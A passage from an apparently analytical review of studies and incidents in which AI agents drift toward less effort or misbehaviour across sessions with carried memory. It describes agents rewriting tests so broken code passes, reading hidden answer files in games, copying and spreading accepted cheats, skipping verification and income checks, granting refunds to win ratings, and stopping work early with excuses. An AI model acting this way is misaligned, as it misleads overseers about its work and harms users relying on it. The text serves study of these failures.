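A change in self-description is weak evidence about ability or effort, but Ding and colleagues also tested a simple formatting rule by asking models, in a chat without tools, for a single command with no introduction. After reading the long programming session, the Anthropic models broke this rule more often. Several models from other companies wrote far longer answers, sometimes at least ten times as long, so they used more tokens than the task required instead of saving effort. The effect was mostly limited to older models, and newer ones often followed strict formats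 almost perfectly.

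## Repeated sessions in which memory is carried over

Some experiments follow an agent through a series of tasks while its conversation, files or notes accumulate. This is closer to the invoice agent's situation than a single long task is. The experiments show what agents leave out as their experience grows, and how much this depends on what is in their records, but none of them compares a thoroughness rule with a speed rule.

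### Less effort from the second task onward

*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on the same tasks, both with a fresh start for each task and in one unbroken session. In the unbroken session, the agent worked through up to 20 office tasks or 40 programming tasks, keeping its conversation and files from one task to the next. The office tasks used a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and contacts, and the programming tasks were real problems from public code repositories. The fresh run of each task served as its baseline, so a change late in the session can't be due to easier tasks.

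All three agents wrote between 20% and 60% fewer tokens in the unbroken session. In the office tasks the drop began at the second task, long before the context was close to full. These are the results for programming, with the fresh runs first:

| Model | Output tokens per task | Files inspected | Share of turns spent testing | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 14,600 to 7,900 | 15.9 to 11.2 | 8.6% to 10.3% | 51.0% to 50.2% |
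| GPT-5.4 | 31,300 to 25,100 | 16.0 to 12.1 | 7.3% to 11.4% | 53.8% to 53.6% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 31,100 to 12,600 | 14.8 to 10.1 | 3.5% to 7.3% | 50.4% to 44.3% |

All three agents used fewer tokens, but for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, learning is a better explanation than cutting corners. Token counts alone can't distinguish between the two. Both agents already knew the repository from earlier tasks, so they opened fewer files, and they solved about as many problems as before. They also kept testing. GPT-5.4 averaged 24.1 turns per task when it started afresh and 17.8 in the unbroken session, but it spent roughly two turns per task on testing in both cases. An agent that wanted to finish early could easily have skipped the tests, whereas GPT-5.4 mostly cut back on reading.

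DeepSeek v4 Pro also spent about two turns per task on testing either way, so a lack of testing doesn't explain why it solved fewer problems. Froger and colleagues found that it committed early to broad, poorly aimed edits. It changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times in the fresh runs. Changing a test so that faulty code passes is a shortcut, and the agent used it more often as it worked more hastily.

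The token savings depended on what was in the context. Opus 4.6 used 50% of the tokens it used in fresh runs in the two tasks before the harness summarised a full context, and 60% in the two tasks after. The figures rose from 78% to 94% for GPT-5.4 and from 29% to 46% for DeepSeek v4 Pro, with no clear change in the number of problems solved. We would expect this if the agents had been relying on details that the summary left out, or if they had been copying examples of recent short work, which a summary removes.

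A larger context made the results look more like drift. With room for a million tokens, the agents kept almost their whole history, and their effort fell further toward the end of each series. They also solved fewer problems than in fresh runs, by 4.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro. But very long contexts also make models less accurate, so the reduced effort may not have caused this drop.

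Reliability can also fall while the average success rate stays about the same. GPT-5.4's average barely changed between fresh runs and unbroken sessions, but the share of programming problems it solved all three times was 44.5% in fresh runs and only 36.9% in unbroken sessions. Each session builds up a different history, which can affect whether the model solves a given problem. A wholesaler with a single invoice agent can judge it by only one history.

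### Checks that disappear

A smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, behaved more like the invoice agent. It solved 45.8% of the programming problems in fresh runs and 25.6% in the unbroken session. As the session went on, it almost stopped testing and more often submitted no changes. These empty submissions accounted for roughly 30% of its decline. Both behaviors save effort, but the model may also have been unable to follow the long history, in which case it might have had nothing to test.

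Training restored much of this model's performance. Froger and colleagues trained it on series of six office tasks that followed about 100,000 tokens of earlier work. It then solved 42.0% of the programming problems in the unbroken session and averaged 2.7 testing turns per task, up from about 1.1. It still used only about half as many tokens as in fresh runs, so most of the reduction did not come from skipping tests. When the model was trained on the same office tasks one at a time, its success rate in the unbroken session stayed low, at 24.4%.

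An agent can also drop checks without deciding to. In the office tasks, agents wrote small scripts to process data and reused them in later tasks. One script fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, even if there were more. Across 1,574 runs that used scripts of this general kind, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time when the script had a fixed limit and 86.7% when it confirmed that it had retrieved everything. The researchers did not assign the scripts at random, so harder tasks may explain part of the gap.

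The invoice agent's record could have the same cause. Suppose it wrote a look-up script on a day with 24 suppliers and set 24 as the limit. On a day with 40 suppliers, the script would look up only 24 and the agent would finish early, as in session 30. The agent would have carried an old assumption forward without any growing preference for speed, and the wholesaler could fix the problem by editing one line.

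### Lessons from easy work

An agent may also learn to save effort on tasks where that is the right choice, and then do so on tasks where it is not. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mathematics problems. On each problem, the agent lost 0.7 points if it used a coding tool and 0.2 if it reasoned without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on a simple problem and 5 on a hard one. The agents worked through rounds of simple problems, with their record added to the prompt and their weights unchanged, and then tried hard ones.

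| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before and after five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.6% to 47.1% | 32.5% to 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% to 24.8% | 54.8% to 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B trained to prefer answers that use the tool | 59.2% to 28.7% | 62.4% to 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained with a bonus for using the tool | 57.3% to 17.2% | 59.2% to 45.2% |

All four agents used the tool less, including the two that had received extra training to use it. This was sensible on simple problems. Using the tool deducts an extra 0.5 points, so on a simple problem it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 42 percentage points (0.5/1.2). On a hard problem, an increase of 10 percentage points is enough (0.5/5).

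By this scoring, the agents were inefficient on the hard problems. The model trained with a bonus saved about 0.2 points per hard problem on average by using fewer resources, but lost 0.7 points through lower accuracy. An agent that weighed this tradeoff well would have kept using the tool. These agents seem more likely to have carried over a routine from simple problems to hard ones, where it no longer worked.

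The invoice agent could make this mistake after a month of invoices from familiar suppliers. If 20 sessions of notes describe look-ups that found nothing wrong, the agent might treat a new supplier with an odd bank account as one more routine case.

Still, the experiment tested only drift toward less effort, because the record always came from simple problems. Han and colleagues also reduced the reward when agents used the tool. To test whether agents learn to save effort more readily than to expend it, researchers could give some of them a record of hard problems where the tool helped. If those agents then used the tool too often on simple problems, the effect would come from following the record rather than from a pull toward efficiency. No rule required agents to use the tool, so they drifted away from a trained tendency rather than an instruction.

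### Records that reward other things

Other agents that learned from their own records moved in directions that did not save effort. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a programming agent work through a set of software problems three times and write down strategies that had helped. They then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. Writing a program takes much more work than refusing in a sentence or two, so the agent did more work with the notes. The comparison was with no notes at all, so part of the effect might come from having any extra text in the context.

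Shao and colleagues also followed a customer service agent over 100 rounds, testing it with the same ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable for most of the first 60 rounds and then suddenly became much worse. The logs show that between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted a refund to a customer with an unreasonable request, and the customer gave it a high rating. This likely caused the change, as the agent then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This is only one agent, but the result fits the idea that a single remembered episode can change behaviour abruptly.

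A refund costs the company money and probably saves the agent little work. The agent learned to please customers because customers gave the ratings.

Han and colleagues found that agents with the same starting tendencies became better or worse behaved depending on what had worked. In one of their experiments, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude, which succeeded only if enough of them took part. Early successes led to more collusion when two or four colluders were enough, while early failures discouraged it when six or eight were needed.

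Telling agents to treat memories only as references and to decide independently helps somewhat. When Shao and colleagues added this instruction, the programming agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. In a separate set of 40 cases, where handwritten histories rewarded choices that harmed customers or companies, the instruction lowered the average rate of unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4%. Without any memory, no model responded unsafely in these cases.

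### Do shortcuts become a habit?

Roth and colleagues describe shortcuts as "addictive" in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, claiming that an agent that takes a shortcut once and then keeps taking it may have formed a habit. They had five models play Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden five-letter word, with the answer stored in files the models could open. Each model played 20 runs of ten games and remembered all its earlier games.

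Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 never took the shortcut. The other three models (GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) often played several games before first taking it, then took it almost every time. The main evidence for calling the behaviour addictive is that the shortcut rate was far higher after a first shortcut than overall.

But this comparison can show a large gap even if no habit forms. Suppose half the runs take the shortcut with probability 0.9 in every game, and the other half never take it. The overall rate is 0.45, but the rate after a first shortcut is 0.9, because only the runs that were prone to shortcuts from the start can have a first one. Pooling results from models with different tendencies would produce the same misleading gap.

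This simple mixture doesn't fit everything Roth and colleagues observed. At a rate of 0.9, the first shortcut would come in the first game in 90% of the prone runs, and by the second game in 99%. The models often played several games before taking a shortcut, so something must have changed during those runs.

The agent's behavior may have changed only because it found the answer, with no change in its willingness to use the shortcut. Suppose an agent has a 15% chance of coming across the answer in each game and always uses it once it knows where to look. About half the runs would have no shortcut in the first four games. Over ten games, the agent would take the shortcut in about 54% of games on average, but in 100% of the games after its first use.

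A separate test in the paper supports this explanation. Roth and colleagues varied how hard the answer was to find. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 took the shortcut every time when the system prompt gave the answer's location, but never when they had to search for it. They therefore probably had clean records over ten games because they didn't look for the answer, rather than because they were committed to fair play. In one Gemini 3.1 Pro run, the agent recalled a method that had worked in the previous game and considered whether it would work again, which also sounds like remembering a technique.

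Researchers could separate the three explanations with two changes to the experiment. They could clear the agent's memory after it first takes the shortcut and let it keep playing. They could also tell an agent where the answer is without giving it a record of having used it.

| Explanation | First shortcut | After the memory is cleared | When told the location, with no record of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
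| Mixture of runs | Mostly in the first game | Prone runs carry on as before | Prone runs use it and the others don't |
| Discovery | Whenever the agent finds the answer | Rate returns to its starting level | Uses it as often as an agent that has used it before |
| Habit | Could come in any game | Rate returns to its starting level | Uses it less often than an agent that has used it before |

The last column is the most useful, because researchers can't tell a habit from a discovery by clearing the memory. They should also assign the records at random. Otherwise, agents that have taken a shortcut may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having had harder words to guess.

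Roth and colleagues also treat repetition as a sign that shortcuts are deliberate, plausibly so, since an agent is unlikely to open the same file in every game by accident. But intent doesn't show that the agent's preferences have changed, because it may have acted just as deliberately in the first game as in the tenth.

It's also unclear how far the shortcut departs from the agent's instructions. The paper's sample prompt for Wordle tells the agent to win quickly, in as few turns as possible. It also says that opening the files doesn't count as a turn, and it doesn't forbid reading the answer. An agent that reads the answer is arguably following the instruction to win quickly. In separate tests on three puzzle games, prompts that explicitly banned unintended behaviour reduced shortcuts but did not eliminate them.

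Froger and colleagues accidentally observed a similar discovery in a pilot run that they excluded from their results. A setup error had left the official fixes within the agents' reach. Agents in an unbroken session learned to find them and solved every problem by the third task. Agents that started each task afresh never did this, because every reset erased what they had found. An agent that carries memory between tasks can therefore keep using a shortcut it found by chance, whether or not its preferences change.

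### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid comes closer to an experiment that could answer the habit question. In one of the experiments with a faulty test, 44% of agents running on GPT-5.6-luna cheated when their record contained no accepted cheat, and 96% did when it contained one. Because the researcher chose what each record contained, a mixture of honest and dishonest agents can't explain the difference.

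However, agents seem to treat a recorded cheat as a working method and its acceptance as permission, rather than repeating a personal habit. Vaid showed agents the same cheat, presented as either a teammate's work or their own earlier attempt. They copied it in 84 of 84 cases when it was a teammate's and in 72 of 84 when it was their own. If cheating were habit-forming, they should have copied their own more often. When the record added that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

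The cheating carried over to new problems mainly within the same conversation. Fresh agents that had only a first agent's written notes cheated only 7 percentage points more often when the first agent had been exposed to an accepted cheat. With 168 agents in each group, the standard error of this difference is about 5 points, so the notes may have had no effect. This is mildly reassuring for the invoice agent, which also relies only on notes. But Vaid's agents faced a different problem each time, while the invoice agent repeats the same job, so a note about skipping look-ups would apply directly to the next day's work.

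Cheating also spread through groups. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On one programming problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread evidently depends heavily on the task and not on exposure alone.

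Models differed just as much. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

None of this shows a pull toward efficiency. The agents that cheated had to write extra code to get around the faulty test, so they probably did more work than honest agents that stopped and reported it. A company whose agents share notes still has reason to worry. If the payment system accepted payments without a look-up and one invoice agent recorded this, other agents that read the note might well skip the look-up too.

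### Preferences in a user's profile

Memories can affect an agent even when they are unrelated to its work. Dabas and colleagues studied users' personal tastes using a benchmark called MemDrift. It contains 105 scenarios, three for each combination of five personal traits and seven fields, from healthcare to marketing. The traits are impatience, frugality, minimalism, comfort with risk and self-reliance. In each scenario, the agent receives personal memories that reflect the trait, neutral memories or no memories, and then makes one tool call.

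Biased memories worsened 38% to 83% of the important settings, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The changes included skipped validation, cheaper service tiers, fewer retries, less detailed logs and missing approval steps. The eight models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-397B and Llama 3.3 70B.

These numbers seem to show a strong pull toward efficiency, but Dabas and colleagues only looked for changes in that direction. All five traits favour faster, cheaper or laxer settings, and none of the memories describe a user who rereads every contract or insists on second opinions. If such memories made agents choose slow and expensive settings just as often, the benchmark would show that agents follow whatever traits they read about. When they studied the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers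 did instruct the model to adopt each trait or its opposite. Biased memories pushed that activity in the same direction as explicit instructions to adopt the trait, and pushing it back restored the right setting in 49 of 66 cases. This doesn't show that memories of careful users would make the agent more careful.

Dabas and colleagues also designed the scenarios as a worst case, revising each one over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2 and keeping the strongest version. The memories often shared words with the tool's settings, such as "quick" or "economy". When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, the increase in drift over neutral memories fell from 43 to 18 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and from 74 to 63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so much of the effect remained, at least for Gemini. The effect also persisted in three widely used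 memory systems, which often stored a personal taste as a general instruction and dropped the context that would have shown it was irrelevant.

MemDrift mostly concerns product efficiency, because the agent does about the same work whether it sets validation to "quick" or "comprehensive". Either setting takes one word. The study also doesn't measure change over sessions, since each test is a single call with a fixed set of memories. It shows how a pull toward efficiency could start once a note about an impatient manager enters the invoice agent's memory, but not how often agents write such notes.

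### Tedious work and stated attitudes

If an agent's work were itself unpleasant in some sense, repetition might affect its effort as it would a person's. For *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026) ran 3,680 sessions in which an agent was "Worker C" on a team summarising technical documents. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In half the sessions, a manager accepted the work quickly and gave clear feedback. In the other half, the manager made the agent revise adequate work five or six times, saying only that it still did not fully meet the standard. The researchers also varied pay, the manager's manners and the threat of replacement.

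Afterwards, each agent completed a survey of political attitudes. Agents that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the system they worked in, by about 2% to 5% on a seven-point scale. Differences in pay and manners had no large effect. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, agents wrote notes for future versions of themselves. New agents then read the notes and did the easy version of the job. Those that read notes from agents that had done the repetitive work showed a similar shift.

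This supports the idea that notes can transmit the effects of one session to the next. But Hall and colleagues measured opinions, not effort. They raise the possibility that dissatisfied agents would shirk or sabotage their work, but leave it for later studies. It is far from certain that dissatisfaction would have this effect. In one note they quote, Gemini 3 Pro warns the next agent about arbitrary rules and then advises it to carry out the task as given. An agent that followed this advice might be cynical but still work thoroughly.

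The repetitive condition was also longer, involved more rejections and gave the agent good evidence that its manager was unreasonable, so a lower opinion of the system might be a fair judgement rather than an effect of tedium. The agents may also have been playing the familiar character of the frustrated employee, and some showed signs of recognising that they were in an experiment.

A follow-up could measure effort directly by giving agents the reversed-instruction test after either kind of work.

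### Notes that lose or outlive the facts

Carried memory can also fail in ways unrelated to preferences. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested ten memory systems with six models, in about 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. They planted facts in the sessions, such as a user's budget or a project decision, and asked about them later. A program compared each answer with the correct value, so the scores don't depend on another model's judgement.

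The researchers distinguish four kinds of failure. A memory system can lose a fact when it condenses its notes. It can keep the fact but retrieve similar ones instead. It can continue using a value that has changed. It can also lose facts after maintenance, such as a switch to a new model.

No system avoided all four. One that repeatedly condensed its notes with GPT-6-luna used an outdated value for only 4% of the facts that had changed, but by session 50 it had lost 97% of the facts that hadn't changed. A simple system that stored and searched the full text of every session lost nothing, but with the same model it answered with an outdated value in 54% of cases. The choice of model made the most difference in the system where the model wrote its own notes. By session 50, that system had lost 76% of the facts with GPT-4o mini, 9% with GPT-6-luna and 1% with Claude Haiku 5.5.

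These failures can change how much work an agent does, in either direction. If the invoice agent's notes are missing a supplier check it has already made, it might repeat the check. If they still list an approval that the company has withdrawn, the agent might skip a look-up it needs. A memory system that tends to lose facts could therefore make an agent appear to drift away from efficiency, and one that tends to keep outdated facts could make it appear to drift toward efficiency, even if the agent's preferences never change.

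The failures are also hard to notice in an agent's output. When Zhu and colleagues embedded their questions in ordinary requests, such as drafting an email to the user's gym, agents made more mistakes than when they answered direct questions. Most of the failed drafts still looked complete, and agents asked the user for the missing detail in only a minority of their wrong replies. Similarly, the wholesaler would see no sign of a failure in the invoice agent's tidy list of payments.

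Zhu and colleagues replaced the model at session 30, partway through a run. Memory systems that stored the original text were almost unaffected, but most systems in which the model rewrites its own notes moved toward the level that the new model reaches on its own. The new model sometimes lost more facts than the old one, even when it was stronger overall.

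## Apparent drift in deployed products

Customers of a commercial agent often don't know when its maker has changed something, whereas Zhu and colleagues knew when they had swapped an agent's model partway through a run. The best-documented case is Claude Code in early 2026. One customer's logs showed a large fall in effort, and Anthropic later traced users' complaints to three changes it had made.

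### One customer's logs

On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed issue 42796 in Claude Code's public repository. In its title, she called the product "unusable for complex engineering tasks". According to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, the issue drew more than 2,200 reactions within days. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked the GitHub account that filed it to Laurenzo.

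*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) presents the same analysis. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it from one engineer's logs of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
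| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The engineer also wrote a script that searched the agent's closing messages for phrases such as "good stopping point" and "not caused by my changes", and forced the agent to continue when it found one. The script fired 173 times between 8 and 25 March, about ten times a day, and never before 8 March.

The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the engineer built the script in response to these incidents and added each phrase after one of them. benvanik also doesn't describe running it over the older sessions. Some of its phrases, such as "known issue" and "next session", also appear in honest reports. The total is uncertain too, because the daily counts add up to 176 and the categories to 149. The interruption figures are better evidence because they adjust for the amount of work, although an engineer who has lost trust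 in an agent may also interrupt it sooner.

The baseline period also contained only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the last period, judging by the percentages in the analysis. Over that time, the engineer went from running one to three sessions at once on two parts of a codebase to running five to ten or more across ten projects, and the later work may have needed a different amount of reading.

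### Three changes by Anthropic

In its postmortem of 23 April, Anthropic attributed the complaints to three changes meant to make the product faster or cheaper to run.

| Change | In force | Intended benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits and lower token use |
| Earlier reasoning deleted after an idle hour, with a fault that repeated the deletion on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper and faster return to idle sessions |
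| Limits of 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final answer | 16 April to 20 April | Fewer output tokens |

The first was deliberate: Anthropic made medium effort the default because, in its own tests, it gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits on most tasks. When users complained, the company made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on medium. A default can therefore determine how much effort an agent uses for most customers, even when they are free to change it.

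The second change concerned the cache, a stored copy of recent context that makes the next call cheaper but expires when a session sits idle. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user returns after an hour to a context of 900,000 tokens and has to pay for all of it again. To reduce that cost, Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. Because of a bug, the harness kept deleting it at every turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. It became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. The repeated deletions also prevented the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits early.

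This fault would look much like goal drift within a session. The agent's behaviour would worsen turn by turn after a break, then return to normal in a fresh session. It most resembles commitment drift, because the plan was no longer in the context.

The length limit passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

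The company says that none of the three changes affected its API, which developers use to call the models directly. Customers could therefore have used the API as a control.

### What the dates leave unexplained

The postmortem does not fully account for the fall from 6.6 to 2.0 in Laurenzo's figures, because the causes it identifies came too late to explain most of it. Laurenzo's comparison ended on 23 March, three days before the cache fault and more than three weeks before the length limit. Only the lower effort setting could have contributed, and the agent was already reading just 2.8 and 3.2 files per edit in the weeks of 16 and 23 February, before that change. InfoQ notes that the postmortem doesn't verify every claim in the analysis but finds that the symptoms "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes.

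The estimates of reasoning length have the same problem. Claude Code stopped including the model's reasoning text in its logs during early March, so the analysis estimated its length from a signature attached to each block, which had correlated with reasoning length at 0.97 while both were visible. The estimated median was 2,200 characters in early February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first five days of March and about 600 after 12 March. By this measure, reasoning became much shorter before Anthropic lowered the default effort setting and did not shrink further afterwards. The engineer may have chosen a setting instead of using the default, which would explain why the change had no visible effect, but benvanik doesn't break the sessions down by setting.

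A new model is one possible cause of the February decline. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code that month, so the sessions of 30 and 31 January must have run on an older model. The highest ratio in the data, 21.8 files per edit, comes from the first few days of the logs. It fell to 6.3 the following week, during the period the engineer considered good. Such a steep drop without any complaint suggests that the ratio depends heavily on the model, the work or both.

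Adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model decides at each turn how much to reason, is another possible cause. On Hacker News, Cherny, posting as bcherny, discussed five transcripts from a user who had requested high effort every time. On the turns where the agent had made things up, including a version number and a list of software packages, it had produced no reasoning at all. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny said the team was investigating and suggested a setting that keeps the amount of reasoning fixed.

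Of the proposed causes, adaptive thinking comes closest to a model saving its own effort, because the model rather than the operator chose to skip the reasoning. The postmortem does not list it as a cause. Five transcripts from a user who had complained are also a small and selective sample, and a model can reason too little on some turns without getting worse over time. Running the same tasks with adaptive thinking on and off would show how much it affects the results.

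Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had quietly rationed it. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), the company acknowledges that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it attributes the problems to the faults described in its postmortem and says it never degrades its models on purpose. Laurenzo's figures offer little support for rationing by time of day. After 8 March, estimated reasoning was 18% shorter outside working hours than during them, the reverse of what users had expected. Laurenzo still infers that reasoning depended on load, partly because the hourly figures had become more variable. However, the most extreme hour contains only 13 blocks of reasoning.

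Nolan also cites two outside measurements. The head of the security firm TrustedSec reported a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. That supports the complaints, although a single percentage combining these measures is hard to interpret. The security company Veracode found vulnerabilities in 52% of tasks with Opus 4.7, 51% with Opus 4.1 and 50% with Sonnet 4.5. These figures cover different models rather than one model over time, and they barely differ, so they are not evidence of a sudden decline.

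Some complaints continued after the fixes. InfoQ reports that Claude Code passed work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expected, and that this was visible only in the detailed logs. One user also found the length instructions still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

### Less effort without a known change of goal

The logs are good evidence that the agent read less before it edited, but they can't establish that it had come to value speed over its instructions. A model limited to less reasoning may not notice that it needs another file, even if it is trying just as hard to follow the user's rules.

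Not every change in the agent's behavior saved effort. Whole-file rewrites rose from 4.9% to 10.0% of its changes to files, and a rewrite usually takes more tokens than a small edit. The agent also broke rules in a set of coding conventions more than 5,000 words long. Some violations shortened the code, such as abbreviated variable names, while others added banned text, such as comments about future phases of work. This mixture fits undirected decay at least as well as a drift toward efficiency.

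The agent's own remarks don't establish whether the drift is real. It called one piece of work "lazy and wrong" after the user had objected, but models tend to agree with a user who has just corrected them. In a note at the end of the analysis, Claude writes that it can't tell from the inside whether it is thinking deeply.

Total usage is also weak evidence of drift. Output tokens rose 64-fold from February to March while the engineer wrote about as many prompts as before. benvanik attributes part of the increase to running more sessions and part to wasted work. But the February figures look incomplete, because they include only 1,498 model requests for the whole month, while the other tables imply about 16,000 tool calls between 30 January and 12 February alone.

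### Records that would have settled it sooner

With a few more records, the engineer could have tested most of these explanations within days.

| Record | What it would have helped to establish |
|---|---|
| Model version for every session | Whether the February decline began with Opus 4.6 |
| Effort setting and reasoning tokens for every request | Whether the new default applied, and whether some turns had no reasoning |
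| Versions of the harness and system prompt | Whether behaviour changed with a particular release |
| Idle time before every turn | Whether the lapses followed breaks of more than an hour |
| Results on fixed probe tasks | Whether a fresh agent also got worse when the work stayed the same |

The probe tasks would have been the most useful. Suppose the engineer had given a fresh agent the same 30 tasks every week since January, through both Claude Code and the API. The likely cause would be the model if results had worsened in both, or the harness if they had worsened only in Claude Code. If results had held steady in both, the engineer could have looked at the new workload or at notes carried over from earlier sessions.

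The number of runs a probe needs depends on what it measures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 80% to 77%, a team would need about 2,900 runs before the change and as many after it. Detecting a rise from 6% to 34% in the share of edits made to files the agent hadn't read would take only about 30 independent edits before and 30 after. Customers who can't afford thousands of runs can therefore still notice a large change in how the agent works, though they would need to check whether the missing steps were necessary.

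Probes also have to resemble real use. The cache fault appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a probe that used fresh sessions would have missed it. Willison, writing the day after the postmortem, had 11 such idle sessions open and estimated spending more time in them than in recent ones. Anthropic's staff missed the fault partly because two unrelated internal changes hid it, and the company then took more than a week to confirm the cause.

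Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the public version, that it will test every system prompt change on each model, and that it will gradually release any changes that might reduce quality. Customers will still need to log versions themselves, because prompts keep changing. As of July 2026, according to Willison, the company had recently cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80%.

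### A credit agent that skipped income checks

A less documented case more closely resembles the invoice agent. *Agentic AI systems don't fail suddenly* (CIO, 2026), by a contributor who evaluates such systems, describes a pilot at a lender. The agent gathered information about applicants, ran checks and recommended a decision, which a human reviewer could accept or override. In the early reviews, it always verified the applicant's income first.

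The team then adjusted the prompts to make the agent more efficient, added a tool for a rare kind of case, upgraded the model and changed how the agent retried failed steps, to reduce delays. When the contributor later ran similar cases repeatedly, the agent skipped the income check in roughly 20% to 30% of them. It reached its conclusions sooner and with less evidence. Reviewers still often agreed with its recommendations.

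The reviewers' agreement is not very reassuring. If 4% of applicants misstate their income and the agent skips a quarter of the checks at random, only 1% of its recommendations will rest on a false figure that a check might have caught. A reviewer who watched a single run would have a 25% chance of seeing a skipped check, compared with about 96% for a reviewer who watched eleven.

This account comes from one consultant, who doesn't name the lender or give the number of runs, so other researchers can't check the percentages. Two of the four changes were meant to increase speed, so the operator's own push for efficiency could have caused the apparent drift, but so could the model upgrade or the new tool. The team could have looked for the cause by undoing the changes one at a time, as Anthropic did with the lines of its prompt. If the changes interacted, the team would have needed to test all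 16 combinations.

CIO recommends comparing an agent with its own earlier behaviour rather than with an abstract standard of what it should do. This is a sensible way to detect a change, but not to judge whether the change is good or bad.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had got worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They asked both models to think step by step and decide whether numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply between the two versions.

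Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noted that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so a change in the model's default guess had looked like a loss of ability. They distinguish capability, which a model mostly acquires in its expensive initial training, from behaviour, which a company can alter cheaply and often through later training.

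Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, and the June version called 99.7% of the numbers composite. This doesn't necessarily contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who had found every version about equally bad, because they had tested only composites with no factor below 30. The revised test drew its composites at random, so roughly four fifths were divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that checked only those three factors and otherwise guessed "prime" would score about 91%, so the March version's 84% doesn't show that it could test for primes.

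The change in effort is harder to dismiss. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version ignored the instruction to reason step by step and replied only yes or no. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this. On a second problem, counting numbers with a certain property, its answers shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10 and its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%.

But the other results don't support a general move toward saving effort. GPT-3.5's answers grew longer and more accurate on both problems over the same three months. When asked for code, the June version of GPT-4 added text that stopped the output from running as written, so it failed the test. These were also different versions of a model answering separate questions, so accumulated work could not have caused the change.

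*ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT more broadly, using a fixed set of questions from 21 benchmarks at monthly and daily intervals. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of its results, most of the shifts on common benchmarks were below 5%. The large changes in their own study may therefore have been specific to certain tasks and prompts, though they would still matter to a customer who depends on one of those tasks.

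### "Lazy" GPT-4

Complaints returned that winter, when users reported that GPT-4 refused work or left it unfinished. On 8 December 2023, OpenAI acknowledged feedback that the model was "getting lazier" but said it had not updated the model since 11 November. In a follow-up quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, the company said it didn't mean the model had changed itself. It said that only some prompts might be affected and that customers and staff could take a long time to notice. On that account, the November update could have caused complaints weeks later, with no further change to the model.

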